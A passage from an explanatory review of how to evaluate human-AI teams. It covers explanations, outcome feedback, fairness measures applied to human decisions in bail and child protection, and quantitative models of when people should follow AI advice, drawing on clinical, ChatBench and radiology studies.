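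That fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them. However, Cohen and colleagues also tried the human-written LSAT explanations from Bansal's experiment, and students who saw those scored only 55.5%. The questions were in words in both cases, so the difference must lie partly in the explanations. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the type of task whether people can check an explanation, and needs to test this on users.

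Evidence seems to be especially useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which people could open two passages of evidence before accepting or declining a model's verdict. Nearly two-thirds opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants relied more on the evidence than on the model's explanations, although they found the explanations useful too.

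Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experienced trivia players who answered questions in teams with AI. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Grounding in evidence was the only leading predictor of both whether the AI was right and whether players would choose its answer. Other features, such as coherent reasoning, were among the best predictors of the AI's accuracy but not of players' choices. Players were drawn to quotations and to wording that resembled the question, so an AI that adds quotations could win more trust without becoming more accurate.

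### Learning from outcomes

An explanation that doesn't let people check an answer might still become useful with practice. If people find out the correct answer after each case, they may learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, by Julian Berger and colleagues (revised August 2026), investigates this by re-analysing the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

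Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback, the correct answer after each case or, occasionally, after a batch of cases. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Berger and colleagues compared synergy across the studies using Hedges' g, the same scale as the meta-analysis.

When people saw explanations but got no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better of the person and the AI, with an average synergy of −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11; 148 effect sizes). When people had both, the estimate was +0.3 (−0.18 to 0.48), based on only 24 effect sizes. These teams may have done better than either the person or the AI alone, but the data are also compatible with no synergy or a small loss. When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

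None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The re-analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Berger and colleagues added other study characteristics to the analysis one at a time to check whether they could explain the result, and the direction of the effect held. The evidence is still correlational, and they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

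In Bansal's experiment, one of the ten with feedback, participants got feedback throughout. Teams that also got explanations achieved synergy, but teams with feedback and no explanations did just as well, so the explanations were probably not the cause. In a comparison across studies, however, the result still counts as support for combining feedback with explanations.

The trivia players in Gor's study got better at using AI over a tournament in which they could see how well each system performed. When their two AI teammates disagreed, the players picked the right answer 27% of the time at first and 75% later. Because the players had several kinds of information, the study can't isolate the effect of explanations.

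Feedback is also harder to get outside an experiment. A trivia player learns the answer almost at once, while a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to language models, according to idw's press release about the study, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026).

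### What explainability measures are good for

Explanations have a better record in debugging, where a developer looks for patterns across many cases and has time to investigate. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset that would not help with other texts. Stefanowski reports that face-recognition models tended to classify people wearing neckties as not smiling. Highlighted images helped the researchers locate the problem, and most of the corrections they tried improved measures of fairness. Fidelity and stability matter here because a developer who follows an inaccurate explanation may fix the wrong thing.

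An auditor can use explanations in a similar way to decide what to investigate. But the bail experiment gives auditors reason not to accept an explanation as proof that a model ignores race, especially if the company under audit chose the explanation. The auditor also needs access to the model to test how changing its inputs affects its outputs.

Counterfactuals can help someone contest a decision. A loan applicant who learns that another £3,000 of income would have changed the result can correct an error in the recorded income or argue that the threshold is unreasonable. The lender can confirm the counterfactual by rerunning the model with the higher figure. Stefanowski cautions that even similar methods can produce very different counterfactuals for the same person, and that no method is best on every measure. A correct counterfactual doesn't establish that the refusal was fair or that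 the applicant would have repaid the loan.

For the same reason, a hospital can't use a high fidelity score as evidence that an explanation makes its nurses' decisions safer. The hospital would need to compare how often nurses accept right and wrong advice with and without the explanation.

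## What bias measures capture and what changes when a person makes the decision

Evaluators usually calculate bias and explainability measures on the model, before anyone acts on its outputs. If officials follow the model more readily for one group than for another, equal outputs can lead to unequal decisions. Officials can also narrow a gap that the model alone would have caused.

### The common measures

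Suppose that a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. The simplest bias measure compares selection rates:

selection rate = people flagged ÷ people in the group

Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity. An evaluator can check for it without knowing who went on to reoffend. But a model could pass by flagging the right people in one group and random people in the other.

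Comparing error rates avoids this problem but requires outcomes:

false positive rate = people flagged who would not reoffend ÷ all who would not reoffend

false negative rate = people not flagged who would reoffend ÷ all who would reoffend

A model satisfies equalised odds if its false positive rate and false negative rate are each the same in every group. Equality of opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only the false negative rates to match.

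Calibration within groups applies to risk scores. A score is calibrated if, for every score s and group g,

P(reoffends | score = s, group = g) = s

Among people with a score of 60%, for example, 60% should reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A model gives everyone a risk score of either 60% or 10%, and the scores are calibrated, meaning that in both groups 60% of people with the high score reoffend and 10% of people with the low score do. The high score must then go to 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Of the 60 people in the first group who do not reoffend, 24 (40%) have the high score, compared with 8 of 80 (10%) in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect predictor can be calibrated and also have equal error rates, so evaluators have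 to decide which measure matters more.

### From flags to decisions

A person's decision adds another step to the calculation:

share affected = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Here f is the share of a group that the model flags, a is the share of flagged people whom officials act against, and b is the share of unflagged people whom they act against. Suppose the model flags 30% of each group and officials detain no one else, so b is zero. If they detain 90% of flagged people in one group and 60% in the other, they detain 27% of the first group and 18% of the second. The model flags both groups at the same rate, but their detention rates differ by nine percentage points.

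Now suppose the model flags 40% of the first group and 25% of the second, partly because police watch the first group more closely. Officials who know this detain 60% of the people flagged in the first group and 88% of those flagged in the second. They therefore detain 24% of the first group and 22% of the second, which reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to two. Whether this is an improvement depends on which flags they dismissed. If they chose at random, they also released people who went on to reoffend.

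Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued in 2019, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, that fairness calculated on a model leaves out the system around it. They called this omission the framing trap. It limits the remedies people consider. In the first example, a developer who looked only at the model would find nothing to fix, and retraining it would not address the officials' behaviour.

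*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) similarly argues that a model's fairness need not carry over to decisions unless people follow the model strictly. It adds that an unfair model doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, because the people who made them before may have been even less fair.

### Unequal use of the same score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people use risk scores the same way for Black and white defendants. They trained a model on US court records to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The model was well calibrated and did not use race. They asked 554 online workers to each estimate the risk for 25 defendants. All the workers saw each defendant's race, and a randomly chosen group also saw the model's score.

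Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (t − c) ÷ (r − c)

The score's influence is (t − c)/(r − c), where c is people's average estimate without the score, t is their average estimate with it, and r is the score. For example, if people estimate 30% on average without the score, and 36.8% when shown a score of 40%, the influence is 0.68. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its average influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups.

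Workers also went above the score in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% with white defendants. Much of this may have been double counting. Workers tended to go above the score for defendants with more prior convictions or missed court dates, which the score already reflected, and Black defendants had more of both on average. After Green and Chen controlled for such differences, race itself did not predict these departures, though it still predicted how much a higher score raised workers' estimates.

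The effect on the estimates was small. Higher scores raised them by 7.5 points on average for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the score also made estimates more accurate, and the share of the possible improvement achieved was similar for both races. The workers were not judges, who have aims besides predicting risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, are concerned that scores may lead officials to give risk more weight at the expense of those aims.

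A later experiment, in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), found a similar pattern. Scores that were higher than people's first estimates influenced them more when the defendant was Black (an influence of 0.35) than when the defendant was white (0.27). But the algorithm alone had a larger racial disparity in its errors than people did with any form of its help, even though people could see race and the algorithm could not.

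### Judges who override scores

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring courts to use a risk score in decisions about release before trial. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to 35% and then gradually fell back. An evaluation they cite found no effect on racial disparities. However, The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail if the defendant was Black. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that the study compared otherwise similar defendants and found that the tool had widened the racial gap.

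A judge's decision can also depend on whether the court attaches a recommendation to the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because judges expected less blame if the defendant reoffended. A bias measure calculated on the scores would miss this effect.

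Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. They found no evidence of a change in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. In the courts where scores had the most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same high score.

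Judges narrowed the age gap in incarceration that the recommendations would have produced. Defendants under 23 tended to have high scores, and following every recommendation would have raised their chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was four points, because judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young people.

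### Child protection workers

Some of the best evidence that people and algorithms can reduce each other's disparities comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the child will be removed from home. The highest scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

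In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared child welfare workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that, in their study, the algorithm's decisions alone would have produced an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with a gap of nine points when workers made the decisions.

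Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to decide alone. They instead compared decisions before and after its introduction. The gap fell by 3.3 points, from 10.9 when staff worked without the tool. The gap in home removals fell by 1.7 points, or about half.

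The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Together they suggest that the team treated the groups more equally than either the staff or the algorithm would have alone, just as a team with synergy in accuracy is more accurate than either member alone. But the studies used different methods, and Vaithianathan develops tools of this kind. The overall gap in investigations also grew again in later years. The gap stayed lower among the highest-risk reports, so the default rule may have mattered more than the score.

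*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in another US county. Teams of social workers reviewed reports about 4,681 children and could see a risk score for some of them. Access to the score reduced later hospital visits for injuries by 29% without changing the overall rate of investigation. Workers who could see the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no measurable increase in harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so this finding rests on few cases.

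Grimon and Mills also estimated that the algorithm, deciding alone, would have created disparities in investigations for Hispanic and low-income children, which the workers avoided by using information the algorithm did not have. The trial did not test this directly, since it had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

### Why the model still needs testing

These workers knew what the score left out and could consult other records. People in other settings have been much worse at correcting a biased model, which is the main argument for continuing to measure bias in the model itself.

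For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

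The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality. Participants were paid according to how well their chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI, so some may have accepted the discrimination for the money. Employers can create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness.

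People may not be able to tell when a model is unfair. In Green and Chen's experiment, workers' ratings of the score's fairness were unrelated to how fair it had been in the cases they saw. Bail judges may also be poor at choosing when to intervene. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) rejects the common assumption that people can independently check an AI and correct its errors.

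Staff sometimes catch a model's errors. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research on a period when a technical fault gave Allegheny's staff some incorrect scores, and staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. But a court or bank can't assume that its own staff will do as well. Sending them only the cases in which the model is uncertain doesn't solve the problem either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lender who reviews such cases may refuse loans the model would have granted. If those refusals fall mainly on one group, its members end up worse off than with the model alone.

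Testing the model also helps evaluators find the cause of a gap in decisions. A nine-point gap could come from the flags, the officials or both, and each case needs a different remedy. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes designing models whose fairness guarantees hold no matter which recommendations people follow. Even with such a model, evaluators would need to see the decisions to know whether the guarantees held in practice.

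### Measuring the decisions

The formulas for selection and error rates work equally well on final decisions. An evaluator can count whom officials detained or investigated instead of whom the model flagged, then compare the team with people alone and, where possible, with the model alone. The Allegheny study shows why selection rates are not enough. Its error counts, converted here to cases per 1,000 reports, were:

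| Kind of error | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child removed within six months | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigation, but no allegation substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Both errors became less common for both groups. The racial gap in unsubstantiated investigations narrowed from 31 to 24 per 1,000, but the gap in missed cases stayed at about 15. A needless investigation burdens the whole family, while a missed case leaves a child in danger, so adding the two errors together would hide who is harmed. How a gap narrows also matters. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that after Allegheny adopted the tool, it investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children.

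Outcome data have their own biases. Removing a child is a decision by the child protection system and the courts, so a family that officials watch closely may be more likely to appear in the first row. In bail cases, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released, so researchers have to estimate the errors in detention decisions, for example by comparing similar defendants who came before stricter and more lenient judges.

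Override rates by group can reveal unequal treatment sooner, because evaluators don't have to wait for outcomes. But evaluators should compare people with the same score and count harsher and more lenient overrides separately. Workers in Green and Chen's study matched the score in 41% of cases for both races, so a single override rate would have shown no difference. Evaluators can also show staff different scores for the same case and see whether the decision changes more for one group. This extends the approach in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*.

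Small samples can make people look biased when they aren't. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 laypeople to grant or deny parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 19 with the AI's recommendations and 14 when the chart was added. Daish and colleagues conclude that explanations of bias make decisions fairer.

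However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and gaps due to chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. A person who tossed a fair coin for every candidate would average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but the observed gaps are too close to the coin-toss figures to credit the chart with the reduction. A court that wants to compare its judges should first calculate how large a gap an unbiased judge with the same number of cases would show.

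## When people follow AI advice and whether they should

A team can make too many errors because people follow bad advice or because they reject good advice, and these problems need opposite remedies. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know whether, in each case, the person was right before seeing the advice, the AI was right, and the final decision was right.

### Eight patterns of reliance

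These three facts can combine in eight ways, which *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls reliance patterns. The table below applies them to 1,000 imaginary cases. A clinician alone would be right in 700 of them and the AI in 800.

| Clinician alone | AI | Final decision | What the clinician did | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept the shared answer | 580 |
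| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Followed right advice | 154 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 66 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected a shared mistake | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared mistake | 80 |

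Campagner and colleagues call the 154 cases "beneficial over-reliance", which is confusing because most researchers use "over-reliance" only for following wrong advice.

This team is right in 580 + 72 + 154 = 806 cases, six more than the AI alone. If the clinician had kept 60 instead of 72 of the 120 answers that only they had right, the team would have been right in 794 cases, six fewer than the AI alone. Changing 12 decisions out of 1,000 is therefore enough to eliminate synergy, which means that the team beats both the person and the AI.

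The condition for synergy follows from the counts. The team and the AI both get the 580 shared answers right. The AI alone would also get the other 220, of which the team loses 66 by rejecting right advice. The team makes up for this loss with the 72 cases in which the clinician rejected wrong advice. The comparison with the clinician alone works the same way:

team beats the AI if wrong advice rejected > right advice rejected (72 > 66)

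team beats the clinician if right advice followed > wrong advice followed (154 > 48)

Campagner and colleagues call these conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. They prove that together they are necessary and sufficient for synergy, as long as people never change an answer they share with the AI. If people do change shared answers, each margin must exceed the number of correct shared answers they abandon minus the number of shared mistakes they correct.

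A more common standard for good reliance is that people accept most of the right advice they get and reject most of the wrong advice. A clinician who rejected the AI's advice in 65 of the 120 disagreements where it was wrong, and accepted it in 154 of the 220 where it was right, would meet this standard. The team would still score 799, which is lower than the AI's score. The AI is right in most disagreements, so rejecting even a modest share of its good advice loses many correct answers. If the clinician rejected 120 or more of the 220 right answers, the team could not achieve synergy even if the clinician caught all 120 errors.

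### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues counted these patterns in seven sets of clinical data. In each set, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Some of the AI systems were real and some simulated. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, cover only cases in which either the clinician or the AI was right, but not both.

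| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Own right answers kept | AI's right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflamed tissue, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
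| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Only the last three teams achieved synergy, and in all three the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. This fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The large gain on spinal X-rays comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so it may not replicate.

In the other four studies, the AI was stronger and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting its mistakes.

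Their own counts suggest nearly the opposite. In those four studies, clinicians kept about 85% or more of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted at most 41% of the AI's correct answers when they were wrong themselves. On the knee scans, radiologists gave up 21 correct answers to follow the AI and rejected 238 correct answers from it. Even if the clinicians had never given up a correct answer, the team would still have done worse than the AI in three of the four studies. The clinicians needed to accept more advice, and a warning about over-reliance might have made their results worse.

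The trap is partly arithmetic, because a stronger AI is right more often when it and a clinician disagree. A clinician who rejects a constant share of its good advice therefore misses more correct diagnoses. The seven studies also can't show that a strong AI changes how people behave, because they used different tasks and participants and none of them varied the AI's accuracy. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may also have made the clinicians reluctant to change it.

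### How often people follow advice, and which advice

Judging people by how each case turned out can be unfair. If an AI is right nine times out of ten on a certain kind of scan, and the clinician only half the time, the clinician should follow the AI, even on the one scan in ten where it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure the strategy.

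They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one. This decision-maker's expected score, R, is the most that a real person could expect to achieve by choosing between the two answers. Synergy means beating R₀, the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The difference, Δ = R − R₀, is the most that collaboration could add.

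Guo and colleagues then work out what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did when the two answers differed. With Rₘ for that score and B for the real person's score,

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases; the term does not refer to discrimination against groups of people.

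Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree about 200 scans. On 100 clear scans the AI is right 90 times, and on 100 blurred scans the clinician is right 80 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the clear scans and the clinician on the blurred ones, and gets 170 right. Always following the AI would get 110 right, so Δ is 60.

Dr Adams follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but on half of the clear scans and half of the blurred ones, and gets only 100 right. The reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is 70 ÷ 60, or 117% of what collaboration could have added. Dr Brown follows the AI on only 60 scans, all of them clear, and gets 138 right. Brown's discrimination loss is zero and the reliance loss is 32 ÷ 60, or 53%. Adams needs to learn which scans the AI reads badly, while Brown should follow it more often. An evaluator who counted only how often each doctor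 followed the AI would fault Brown but not Adams.

Guo and colleagues used this method to re-analyse three experiments. In the LSAT task from Bansal's experiment, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People followed the AI slightly too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have achieved almost nothing. These teams achieved synergy but captured only a small part of the possible gain.

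In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. Failure to achieve synergy there is therefore little evidence of how well people used the advice. Telling participants the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of important words, but similar reliance loss.

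In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had less reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but slightly more discrimination loss. Asking people to answer first may therefore improve how often they follow an AI without helping them recognize when they should.

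The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is unique, because the data can't show how often each party would be right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main estimate in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know the answers, which exaggerates what a real person could achieve, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. The method assumes that people choose one of two answers, so it doesn't suit someone who averages their own risk estimate with the AI's. It also can't show whether a person with high discrimination loss has misjudged the AI or themselves.

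### Counting the same evidence twice

To judge the value of an AI's advice, people also need to know how much of it is new to them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes a key test result into account, so the doctor counts the result twice and becomes too confident. The paper describes the benefit of AI advice as the value of its new information minus the loss from using the advice badly, so advice does harm when the loss is larger.

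*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of information overlap and correlation neglect. Information overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Correlation neglect means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what the person already knew.

In the model, a person has to choose between two equally likely answers. The person and the AI each hold a number of cues, or small pieces of evidence. The more cues they hold and the more informative each cue is, the higher their capability, τ. Someone who decides alone has an accuracy of

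accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ ÷ 2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%, and a capability of 0.5 gives 69.1%.

With advice, the person multiplies their own evidence by a weight w_H, multiplies the AI's evidence by a weight w_A, adds the results and picks the answer that the total favours. The team's accuracy is Φ(r), where

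r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) ÷ √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A τ_A λ))

Here τ_H and τ_A are the capabilities of the person and the AI, and λ is the overlap. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the total points to the right answer, and the bottom measures how much it varies by chance. The last term under the root penalizes overlap, because any misleading cue that both hold counts twice.

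The weights depend on the person's awareness of the overlap, α, which runs from 0 to 1, and on their trust in the AI, β, which is 1 when they give its evidence full weight:

w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) ÷ (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = βτ_H(1 − αλ) ÷ (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

A person who completely neglects correlation has an α of 0. They give their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β, however much the two overlap. A person who is fully aware of the overlap would give the AI no weight if their own evidence already included all of the AI's.

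The table below uses a person with a capability of 1 and an AI with a capability of 0.5. The person is 76.0% accurate alone.

| Overlap | Ignores overlap, full trust | Ignores overlap, half trust | Aware of overlap, full trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| Half | 77.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 74.9% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

Even this fairly weak AI adds nearly five points when there is no overlap. When the overlap is complete, it provides no new information, and a person who double-counts the shared information does worse than they would alone. If that person fully trusts the AI, the harm starts when the overlap exceeds 75%. Low trust reduces the harm from complete overlap but wastes useful information when there is no overlap.

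A more capable AI can even make such a person slightly worse. With complete overlap and full trust, raising the AI's capability from 0.1 to 0.33 lowers the team's accuracy from 75.2% to 74.8%, because the person has more evidence to count twice.

Kong and colleagues conclude that an organisation should withhold advice from an AI that is weak and repetitive, show people advice from a moderately capable one, and let a strong one decide alone. The range of AI capability in which showing advice is best narrows as the overlap between the AI and the person grows. If the person fully trusts the AI and ignores overlap, then at 50% overlap the team does better than either would alone as long as the AI's capability is below about 1.6 times the person's. At 90% overlap, this is true only if the AI's capability is between 0.8 and 1.07 times the person's.

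They also conclude that, as AI improves, the AI alone eventually outperforms the human-AI team, as long as there is some overlap. This conclusion depends on people never learning to allow for the overlap. In the model, a team whose human member had full awareness and full trust would never do worse than the AI alone.

### ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Chang and colleagues asked online workers to use a chatbot to help answer 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. Workers earned $5 plus ten cents for each right answer. Some tried each question alone before using the chatbot, and others could use it immediately.

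Chang and colleagues also gave the questions to each model alone, 50 times. Working alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 points more accurate than Llama, but people using GPT-4o were only five to nine points more accurate than people using Llama. Workers' messages were often more ambiguous than the full test questions, which made the chatbots' task harder. Workers also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o. A buyer who compared only the models' scores without users would have greatly overestimated the benefit of choosing GPT-4o.

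Kong and colleagues used data from 643 workers but analysed only the 315 who had answered alone first and then received a definite recommendation. These workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o achieved alone. With Llama they reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

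According to the model, workers gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the ideal weight (95% confidence interval 24.6% to 32.2%). Double-counting could do little harm because the AI's evidence overlapped little with the workers' own, by an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral judgement. Kong and colleagues could rule out complete correlation neglect, but they couldn't tell how aware of the overlap workers were, as one method gave an estimate of 0.32 and another gave 1.

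Workers gave GPT-4o's answers only a quarter of the ideal weight, yet when they disagreed with it they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often the model got that question right in up to 50 attempts, which may partly explain the low figure. Workers saw a single conversation, so they couldn't know that GPT-4o would have given the same answer 49 times out of 50, and they had no way to give its answer the ideal weight.

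Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that did have this information. When the worker and the AI disagreed, the rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. They could read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, while the rule used only their confidence and Llama's record.

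Kong and colleagues call their model's weighted sum "a substantial simplification" of how people reason. They assume that there are two equally likely answers, although ChatBench questions have four options, and that the AI conveys all of its evidence to the person. The accuracy formula gives 84% for GPT-4o alone instead of the actual 88.4%, so they report observed accuracy throughout. They also estimated overlap from how hard people in general found each question, because they couldn't observe what each worker knew. The model helps explain how good advice can do harm, but a hospital shouldn't use its thresholds to decide when to automate.

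### Radiologists and chest X-rays

The best evidence on how professionals combine an AI's evidence with their own is the study of 227 radiologists that Rajpurkar described in his talk. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of each of several conditions. Depending on the case, they saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and never received clinical histories.

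Agarwal and colleagues wanted to compare the same radiologist's reading of the same patient with and without AI, but a radiologist who has seen a case before may remember it. They therefore ran the experiment in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 different patients each, 15 with each combination of information.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients with all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
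- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The results were similar in all three. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured each reading's accuracy by its agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

Given one patient with a condition and one without, the AI gave the higher probability to the one who had it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have reached 88%. But Rajpurkar reported that radiologists did no better on average with the AI's help and took 4% longer. The AI did influence them, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

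The average combined gains and losses in accuracy. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it reduced accuracy among those who had been confident, usually correctly, that a condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source, using the equation

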